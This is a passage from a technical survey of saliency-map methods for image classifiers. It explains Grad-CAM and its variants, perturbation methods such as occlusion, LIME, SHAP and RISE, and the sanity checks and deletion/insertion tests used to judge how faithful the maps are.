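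On CAM's architecture, Grad-CAM reduces to CAM. There the score depends on each activation through $w_k^c A^k_{ij}/Z$, so every cell of map $k$ has the same gradient, $w_k^c/Z$. The average is also $w_k^c/Z$, and therefore

$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(M_c(i,j)\big)$$

Rescaling removes the factor $1/Z$. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is thus simply CAM with the negative cells set to zero.

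### The choice of layer and the coarse grid

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise, because its maps respond to meaningful features such as object parts and still record location, which fully connected layers discard. When they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse. More nonlinear layers also separate earlier maps from the score, so a single average gradient describes their effect less well. A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps at the corresponding point, so Grad-CAM cannot be applied to it directly.

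The last layer has a coarse grid. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels in VGG-16 and 32 by 32 in ResNet-50. The heatmap's smooth edges come from interpolation and add no information. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles because the grid was coarse. A finer grid can help. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt GoogLeNet so that its last maps measured 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7, the share of ImageNet photographs in which it failed to name and locate the object fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, even though it classified less accurately.

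The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM is common in research on tissue images. It also warns that users must choose the layer carefully and that the heatmap may highlight background or imaging artefacts. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes an extreme case. When a variant of ResNet-18 classified wafer defects, its Grad-CAM heatmaps had almost the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer in all nine classes. The heatmaps seemed to differ by class when drawn over the images, mostly because the wafers showed through.

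### Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM can show that the network relied on the cat in a photograph, but not whether it relied on the cat's stripes. Guided backpropagation gives that detail. It computes a gradient for each pixel, but at every ReLU in the backward pass it passes on only positive gradients, and only where the activation was positive. However, it barely distinguishes between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look nearly identical.

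Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map, then multiplies it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map. The product is zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, so the dog disappears from the map for "tiger cat" while the cat's stripes and pointed ears remain. In a user study, people recognised the explained class more often from these maps than from guided backpropagation alone.

The fine detail is weak evidence of what the network used. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) cites earlier work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. The stripes may therefore appear because they are in the photograph, whether or not the network used them.

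### The original test on ImageNet

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM could locate objects, using a VGG-16 trained only on class labels. They kept the part of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. A result counted as correct only if the class was right and the box matched the one people had drawn. The table shows the error rates in per cent. The top-5 error allows five guesses at the class.

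| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| CAM | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they made the case for Grad-CAM: it located objects about as well as CAM and left the classifier unchanged, whereas CAM's altered network lost about 3 points of accuracy. (The loss is larger than in Zhou and colleagues' own figures because this version of the original VGG-16 was slightly more accurate.)

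The table does not show that Grad-CAM placed its heatmaps better than CAM did. A wrong class counts as a localisation error, and the network altered for CAM misclassified more photographs. Among the photographs that each network classified correctly, the figures imply that CAM located the object in about 64% and Grad-CAM in about 62%. CAM also had the lower top-5 localisation error.

Locating objects does not make a heatmap faithful, so Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much covering each patch changed the score, and compared the results with the heatmaps. Grad-CAM agreed with the results better than the other methods did, but the agreement was weak. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

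In another experiment, heatmaps led Selvaraju and colleagues to a fault in their training data. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the training images of doctors showed men while 93% of those of nurses showed women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90% and the heatmaps shifted to features such as white coats and stethoscopes. Balancing the images might have improved accuracy regardless of what the heatmaps showed.

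### What averaging loses

Grad-CAM uses one weight for a whole feature map, although the later layers may treat the same pattern differently in different places. Take a single map of 2 by 2 cells whose only activation, 4, is at the top left:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a layer has one feature map with four cells. One cell has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 1, and the other three have activations of 0 and gradients of −1. The average gradient is $(1 - 1 - 1 - 1)/4 = -0.5$. Grad-CAM multiplies the activation of 4 by this weight, gets −2 and clips it to zero, so the heatmap is blank. But if the layers after the map are linear, the active cell added 4 to the score and the other cells added nothing. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives these correct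 values.

Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, uses this elementwise product:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

The map $H_c$ is the product of gradient and input from the previous section, applied to feature maps instead of pixels. The proof that it is faithful covers networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. There the class score is a linear function of the activations, so the product is exact, as it was for the linear classifier. Each value $H_c(i,j)$ is the amount that cell added to the score, and the values add up to $S_c - b_c$. Grad-CAM would average the weights of different cells, so its map would not match the network's calculation of the score.

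| Layers after the last feature maps | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer (ResNet, DenseNet) | Exact, same as CAM | Exact, same as CAM |
| One fully connected layer without pooling | Not exact | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16) | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"Exact" applies only to the values at the last convolutional layer, before the ReLU and rescaling. HiResCAM therefore has a proven advantage only for networks with one fully connected layer and no pooling. This is a narrow group. For their experiments, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the usual pooling.

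In those experiments, Grad-CAM's heatmaps were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's, and people more often judged them to be focused on the object. They also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant). But HiResCAM is provably exact on these networks, so Grad-CAM's heatmaps were less faithful even though they looked more plausible. Such heatmaps can mislead in medicine. For a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall when explaining findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

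Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for the opposite error, heat where there should be none. They permanently set to zero all weights from the bottom nine of the 14 rows of cells in a variant of VGG-16, then trained it on ImageNet. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the photograph, therefore could not affect the score. The network still classified 66.5% of photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% with no weights set to zero. The test images showed one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the bottom 54 rows.

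The strip should receive no heat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the heatmap inside the strip by the norm of the whole heatmap. The ratio averaged 22.7% for Grad-CAM. A feature map that mattered in the upper part got a positive weight, which Grad-CAM also applied to the lower part.

HiResCAM put no heat in the strip, because the gradients of the masked cells are zero. But it left the bottom 61% of the photograph blank, although only 24% had no effect on the score. The other pixels in the blank area influenced the score through cells higher up, and enlarging the grid assigned their influence to the wrong place. So a heatmap can be wrong about the pixels even when the method treats the cells correctly.

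### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM

Most later variants keep one weight per feature map and change how to compute it. Grad-CAM++, by Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), addresses photographs with several objects of the same class. Suppose three such objects activate three different maps, covering 15, 4 and 2 of the 80 cells, with a gradient of 1 at each active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller objects fade from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and multiplies each by a coefficient meant to even out such differences:

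$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a^{k,c}_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the methods by average drop, the percentage by which the class probability falls when the network receives only the highlighted parts of the photograph. The average drop on ImageNet with VGG-16 was 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM.

The coefficients probably explain little of this improvement. In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) found errors in the derivation of the coefficients and showed that nearly all of them are close to 1/2 in practice. A constant coefficient would leave the three weights in the ratio 15 to 4 to 2, without the intended correction. When Lerma and Lucas dropped the negative gradients from Grad-CAM, they got almost the same heatmaps and nearly the same gain.

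The gain also depends on the network and the data. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the average drop was 97.4% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM++ maps looked sharper, with heat only on the fingers, but the network used the whole hand.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows an example in which the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight raises the class score least when the network receives only the region that map highlights. The method therefore measures each map's effect on the class score directly instead of using gradients. It enlarges each map to the size of the photograph, scales its values to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the photograph by it, and runs the result through the network. Maps that produce higher class scores get larger weights in the final sum. This requires one forward pass per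 feature map, or 2,048 for the last layer of ResNet-50.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Score-CAM had an average drop of 31.5%, against 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 45.5% for Grad-CAM++. But the measure is biased towards Score-CAM, which chooses its weights by a similar procedure of masking the photograph and recording the score. Score-CAM also still applies one weight to each whole map. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network, the ratio for the dead strip was 19.9% for Score-CAM and 28.8% for Grad-CAM++. Score-CAM's ratio was only slightly better than Grad-CAM's.

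Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on such methods and found no weighting rule that guarantees faithfulness, fine detail and little computation together. One recent method, Finer-CAM, keeps the weighting rule but explains the difference between two class scores, for example those of two albatross species, instead of a single score. On CAM's architecture, this means replacing the weight $w_k^c$ with $w_k^c - w_k^d$, where $d$ is the other species, so features that count equally for both cancel out. This improved localisation on CUB for both Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, but it works best when the second class looks similar to the first.

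## What can be learned by altering the input instead?

Perturbation methods hide parts of the photograph, run the network again and attribute the change in the score to the hidden parts. Like gradient methods, they are post-hoc. But gradient methods need access to the network's internals, while most perturbation methods need only its outputs and so work on any architecture, even on a model that outsiders can query but not inspect. They need many forward passes, whereas a gradient needs one backward pass.

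### Occlusion

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

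*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives the procedure as a sum over $n$ masks, here without the final rescaling:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - M_i)\left(1 - \frac{f(x \odot M_i)}{f(x)}\right)$$

Each mask $M_i$ is 0 under the patch and 1 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $f$ is the class probability. If the albatross probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the patch covers the beak, every pixel under the patch gets $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$ from that position.

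A 16-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has $(224 - 16)/8 + 1 = 27$ positions in each direction, so the full map takes $27 \times 27 = 729$ forward passes. With steps of 4 pixels, it takes 2,809.

### When one part can replace another

Occlusion hides one region at a time, so it fails when regions can stand in for each other. Suppose the albatross score is 1 whenever the beak or the wings are visible, and 0 otherwise. Covering either one alone leaves the score at 1, so both get an attribution of zero, although together they account for the whole score. This is the same saturation problem as before, but with whole body parts hidden instead of tiny changes made to the input. If the score instead required both parts, covering either one would reduce it to 0, so each would get an attribution of 1 and the attributions would add up to 2.

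Shapley values avoid both errors, because they average over all orders in which the parts could appear. If either part is enough, the one that appears first gets the full 1, and if both are needed, the one that appears last does. In both cases each part averages one half. For $M$ features, with $v(S)$ as the score when only the features in $S$ are visible, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

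where $N$ is the set of all features. The exact calculation needs the score for every subset. That is 1,048,576 forward passes for 20 image regions, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also hides several regions at once. It imitates the network near one photograph with a linear function:

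1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Switch random superpixels off by greying them out, and run the network on each altered image. Record each pattern as a vector $z$ of ones (on) and zeros (off).
3. Give each sample a weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
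4. Fit $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ by minimising $\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$, where $f(z)$ is the network's output for the altered image. Keep only a few superpixels, for example ten.

The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution of superpixel $i$. In one photograph, an Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an easy test with a known answer. They trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. For a husky that was misclassified as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

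Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that the same regression yields Shapley values if the weights are chosen differently. Their method is called SHAP, and this version of it Kernel SHAP. For a sample with $s$ of $M$ regions visible, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M - s)}$$

With ten regions, Kernel SHAP gives a sample with one or nine visible regions a weight of 0.1, and a sample with five a weight of about 0.0014. The full and the empty image have infinite weight, so the fit must match both exactly, which makes the attributions complete. LIME gives more weight to images close to the original, whereas Kernel SHAP gives nearly empty images as much weight as nearly full ones.

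Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties. The attributions add up to the output, the attribution of an absent feature is zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's effect in every context. The proof assumes that the score of a photograph with missing parts is already defined. Users can question this premise, as they can question a premise of the uniqueness proofs for integrated gradients.

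### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the regression with an average. RISE draws a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is on or off with equal probability, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the photograph, and crops it at a random offset. It multiplies the photograph by this mask and records the class probability. After $N$ masks, the attribution of pixel $\lambda$ is

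$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, here one half. This is roughly the mean probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, that reading ignores the enlargement, which also produces values between 0 and 1. In a photograph of several sheep, RISE showed that ResNet-50 had reported a cow because of the one black sheep.

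Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 RISE masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In deletion and insertion tests on ImageNet, RISE beat occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM on both networks. But the comparison was uneven, since they gave LIME 1,000 samples and moved occlusion's 64-pixel patch in 8-pixel steps, which allowed only 441 positions.

The beak and wings show how much the methods differ on the same network. The table gives each part's attribution, calculated over all combinations of visible and hidden parts.

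| Method | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, all samples weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, weight divided by 4 for each hidden part | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.5 |

As LIME's weights get steeper, its results get closer to those of occlusion. Consistent with this, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the choice of weights significantly changes how a method credits non-linear effects. RISE gives even irrelevant background a positive value, so only the differences within its map are informative.

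### Learned masks

Instead of averaging over many masks, one can search for a single informative one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the photograph stays intact and 0 where $\Phi$ blurs it or fills it in, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on hiding pixels. A second version searches for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score. If the beak or the wings alone would be enough, the first version has to hide both, while the second keeps only one. The search takes 300 steps of gradient descent per photograph, so this method does need access to the network's gradients.

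For an image of chocolate sauce, the mask hid a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, probably because ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. In an image of a truck, another method's heatmap highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the predicted probability of a truck from 0.717 to 0.850.

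The result depends on $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the mask's size against the score, although the two have no common unit. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) therefore fixes the visible area in advance, at values from 5% to 80%, and searches for the best smooth mask at each. The explanation is the smallest area that scores at least as high as the whole photograph. For a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than all of it, which suggests that the rest contained evidence against the class. In theory no smaller smooth mask could do as well, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best mask of a given size.

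*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) trained a second network to produce the mask in one pass. The masks located objects better when the researchers kept training the classifier on masked images as well (33.2% error, against 36.1% with a fixed classifier). But masks made this way show what any classifier could use, and Phang and colleagues warn that they may not explain a particular one.

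### What the operator chooses

Every perturbation method has settings that change the map. For occlusion, the most important is patch size. A small patch may leave enough of the beak visible for the network to recognise it, while a large one covers the beak, the eye and some grass together. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

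Segments limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME cannot explain this decision because no superpixel is responsible for it. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) compares masking with gradient methods on networks that assign a class to every pixel. Masking the cells of a fixed grid was better than gradient methods at identifying the pixels whose removal hurt the prediction most, but it missed thin structures, and its maps were less stable under small changes to the image. The comparison somewhat favours masking because the test also masks pixels.

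The fill colour has the same effect as the baseline of integrated gradients, so a black patch would again make a blackbird's plumage seem unimportant.

The number of samples determines how noisy the map is. Two runs of LIME or RISE on the same photograph give somewhat different maps, and halving the random error takes four times as many samples. Petsiuk and colleagues still found background noise in some RISE maps, especially for photographs with objects of different sizes. More samples take longer to compute, and in 2016 LIME needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network.

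### Images unlike any in the training data

The main objection to all these methods is that the score may fall because the network was not trained on such images, and not because the beak is gone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection against deleting pixels. The alteration can even introduce new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon.

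Learned masks make the problem worse, because optimisation favours masks that exploit such weaknesses. Some of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp artefacts to the sky but left the pole it should have deleted. They countered this by shifting the mask at random, computing it on a coarse 28 by 28 grid and penalising rough shapes. They then simplified the masks and applied them to 5,000 photographs, using blur, noise and a constant colour as fills. All three fills quickly suppressed the score, so the masks' effect did not depend on one particular fill.

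Blurring avoids hard edges and foreign colours, but it may remove too little information. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. They therefore start the insertion test with a blurred image but use a constant colour for deletion.

Inpainting goes further by having a generative model paint a plausible background over the gap. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists prompts for this, such as a request for a photorealistic natural background, along with an automatic instruction not to paint the removed class again. The explanation then also depends on how the inpainting model tends to fill the gap. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) checks for this. The study removed objects from scenes to see which ones mattered for models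 that describe images in words, then recreated all 1,306 altered scenes with a very different inpainting model. The difference it had found between people and models remained. More natural fills do not necessarily improve heatmaps. With Phang and colleagues' fixed classifier, the error in locating objects was 36.1% without any fill, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two generative models, although this measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

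SHAP defines the score of a partly hidden photograph as the average score over all real photographs that match the visible part, which is the ideal behind inpainting. This average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee use a shortcut that draws the missing features independently of the visible ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the shortcut matches the original definition only if the features are independent, which the parts of a photograph almost never are.

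Realistic replacement also has a drawback, because it can give credit to features that the network ignores. Suppose half the training photographs show an albatross on grass, the other half show a gull on sand, and the network uses only the bird. Its albatross score is 1 for an albatross and 0 for a gull, with an average of 0.5. For an albatross on grass, independent replacement attributes the whole rise of 0.5 to the bird and none to the grass, which matches what the network uses. Realistic replacement attributes 0.25 to each, because visible grass implies an albatross. Someone who wants to know what the network computes may therefore prefer independent replacement, even though it produces unnatural images.

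### Learning or searching for a ranking

Two methods from 2026 optimise the order of importance directly. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer network, AHA, to produce maps that do well in deletion and insertion tests. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so they replaced it during training with a smooth approximation. They also ranked the cells of a grid instead of single pixels, and varied the grid at random so that the explainer could not exploit individual pixels. The trained explainer needs one forward pass per photograph, and a few gradient steps on that photograph can refine the map. The table shows results for a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. TIS, an earlier method, removes subsets of the transformer's patches.

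| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% |

AHA leads in the first two columns partly because it trains on those measures. For this network, TIS stayed ahead on average drop, which AHA does not train on, but the refined AHA led on that measure for a second transformer with larger patches. Schinagl and colleagues report that further tests also favoured AHA. Each new classifier needs its own explainer. The scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels, so Schinagl and colleagues averaged them over black, grey and blurred images.

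*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only forward passes. It starts from greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. For 64 regions this takes $64 + 63 + \dots + 1 = 2{,}080$ evaluations, and it can still miss combinations. If the score rises only when beak and wings are both present, adding one alone doesn't help, so greedy search may not pick either first. One of the paper's methods, CoPAIR, merges the regions into larger groups, tests the best groups singly and in pairs, and starts the greedy search from the highest-scoring group or pair. The other, TRACE, searches for the best set of exactly $k$ regions. It samples many such sets, makes the regions in the highest-scoring ones more likely to be sampled in the next round, and returns the best set found in any round.

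Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on models that answer questions about images, using cases where the model wrongly reported an object. A single mask corrected 94.44% of the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and 96.00% of those of LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Masking a small set of regions can evidently change these answers. But TRACE picks the best of many altered images, so some corrections may occur because masking affects the model's output in odd ways, not because it removes misleading evidence.

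## Do saliency maps show what the network computed?

Different methods often give different heatmaps for the same photograph and network, and there is no known correct heatmap to compare them with. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They change the network and check whether the heatmap changes with it, or change the photograph and check whether the class score responds as the heatmap implies.

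### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. The parameter test replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the first. After each step, the researchers recompute the heatmap for the same photograph and compare it with the original. At the end no learned weights are left, so a heatmap that still looks the same cannot have depended on them.

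In the label test, a second network is trained on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images. If its heatmaps look like those of a properly trained network, the method does not show how the network connects images with labels.

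Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. For a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline stayed visible in their maps after the weights in several blocks of an Inception network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the signs became scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost immediately.

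The maps that failed resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has one convolutional layer and sums its ReLU activations. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are on. In an evenly coloured area, the nearby ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradient changes. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

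For integrated gradients, the outline comes from the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, which with a black baseline is the photograph itself. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this factor in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onward. In a language model that classifies short texts as positive or negative, integrated gradients passed the parameter test with or without the factor. That model represents each word by many numbers, whose attributions largely cancel when added up. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) found that integrated gradients also did fairly well under randomisation in a weather model.

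*A Note about* (2018), a response to an early version of the tests, prints the sum of the attributions under each map. By completeness, this sum changes with the class score as the weights change, but rescaling the map into colours removes it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes no difference to what people see. So the attributions changed with the network, but a person could not tell this from the picture.

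### Objections to the randomisation tests

A heatmap may also stay the same after randomisation because the correct map stays the same. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object in the image. Even a random network responds to its strokes, so a faithful map could highlight the digit both before and after randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore uses tasks in which the correct map has to change. In one, two ImageNet photographs appear together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting both pictures for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one. The maps were examples compared by eye, but they show that the earlier failure was not due to the method alone. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*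 (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes that a failed test shows only that, for the method and task tested, the architecture is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues partly relied on SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. One of its terms contains the covariance of the patches, which is zero on average for independent noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise therefore gets a nearly ideal score, which favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. Other measures have the opposite problem. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a smooth heatmap and the map from the randomised network had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the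 0.10 expected by chance.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced the noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad then did worse. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only a small part of the gap.

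Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top down. If the lower layers do not respond to the lake behind a fish, no weights in the upper layers can make the score depend on the lake, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNets, maps can also stay similar because skip connections carry activations unchanged past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should stay partly the same.

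*FedXCrop* (2026) randomised a crop-disease network in stages, starting with the final classifier, and measured the rank correlation between the saliency maps from before and after. For Grad-CAM, the correlation fell to 0.39 as soon as the final classifier was random. For SmoothGrad, it was still 0.81 after the next block was randomised and fell to 0.32 only when deeper blocks were random too. *FedXCrop* treats this as a partial failure of SmoothGrad, but some of the similarity may be legitimate, since most of the network was still intact when the correlation was 0.81.

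Hedström and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the original network only with a fully random one and measuring the rise in the map's entropy, or disorder, rather than the similarity between the two maps. No method was best on all datasets and networks. Randomisation tests also rank methods differently from tests that alter the image. When Binder and colleagues covered image regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both in randomisation tests.

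The tests can still rule methods out. If a map does not change when all the weights are randomized, on a task where the correct map would change, it cannot help anyone find faults in the network. Passing is much weaker evidence, because noise also passes. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient, and the scores are a poor basis for ranking methods.

### Deletion and insertion curves

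Deletion and insertion tests keep the network fixed and change the image. Suppose the albatross photograph has four regions, and a network computes the albatross probability by starting at 0.1 and adding 0.4 if the beak is visible, 0.3 for the wings, 0.1 for the grass and 0 for the sky. Heatmap A ranks the regions beak, wings, grass, sky. Heatmap B ranks them grass, sky, beak, wings. The table shows the probability after each step.

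| Test | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Deletion, B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.625 |
| Insertion, A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| Insertion, B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.375 |

The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines connect the points. A good heatmap has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion, so A does better on both tests. The two tests must agree here because the contributions add up. They can disagree when regions interact, because a heatmap scores well on deletion by ranking first the regions the network needs, and on insertion by ranking first the regions that are enough by themselves. Both tests use only the order of the regions, so they cannot detect a heatmap that ranks the beak first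 but greatly exaggerates its share.

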